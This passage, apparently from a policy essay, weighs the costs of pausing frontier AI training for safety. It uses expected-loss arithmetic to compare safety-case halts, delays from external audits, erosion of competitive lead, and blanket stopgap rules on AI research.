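OpenAI has already accepted some burdens of this kind. In August 2026 it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and said its largest planned run was still on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their outputs.

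Waiting for outside auditors could cost much more. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months. At $100 million a fortnight, a halt of that length would cost about $650 million. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, that is more than the expected loss from continuing after a reliable failure. Auditors would need to make a quick provisional decision or do most of their work before the test.

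One drawback of halting development is that competitors can catch up. Westover estimates that the United States is several months ahead of China in AI. If the lead is six months, a two-week halt over a false alarm uses up about a twelfth of it, and a three-month halt uses up half. A rule that applied to every developer would avoid most of this loss. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and accepts that developers should prioritize meeting safety standards over increasing capabilities.

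For now, Westover would rather not make a halt depend on safety cases at all. Proposed stopgaps include forbidding companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research and limiting the computing power they spend on such research. Regulators could enforce these rules without deciding whether a particular model was safe, but the rules would slow safe and unsafe projects alike. In the example, this is like pausing every run without testing it, when each has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Each pause would cost $100 million and avoid an expected loss of $50 million if a disaster would cost $1 billion, or an expected loss of $5 billion if a disaster would cost $100 billion.
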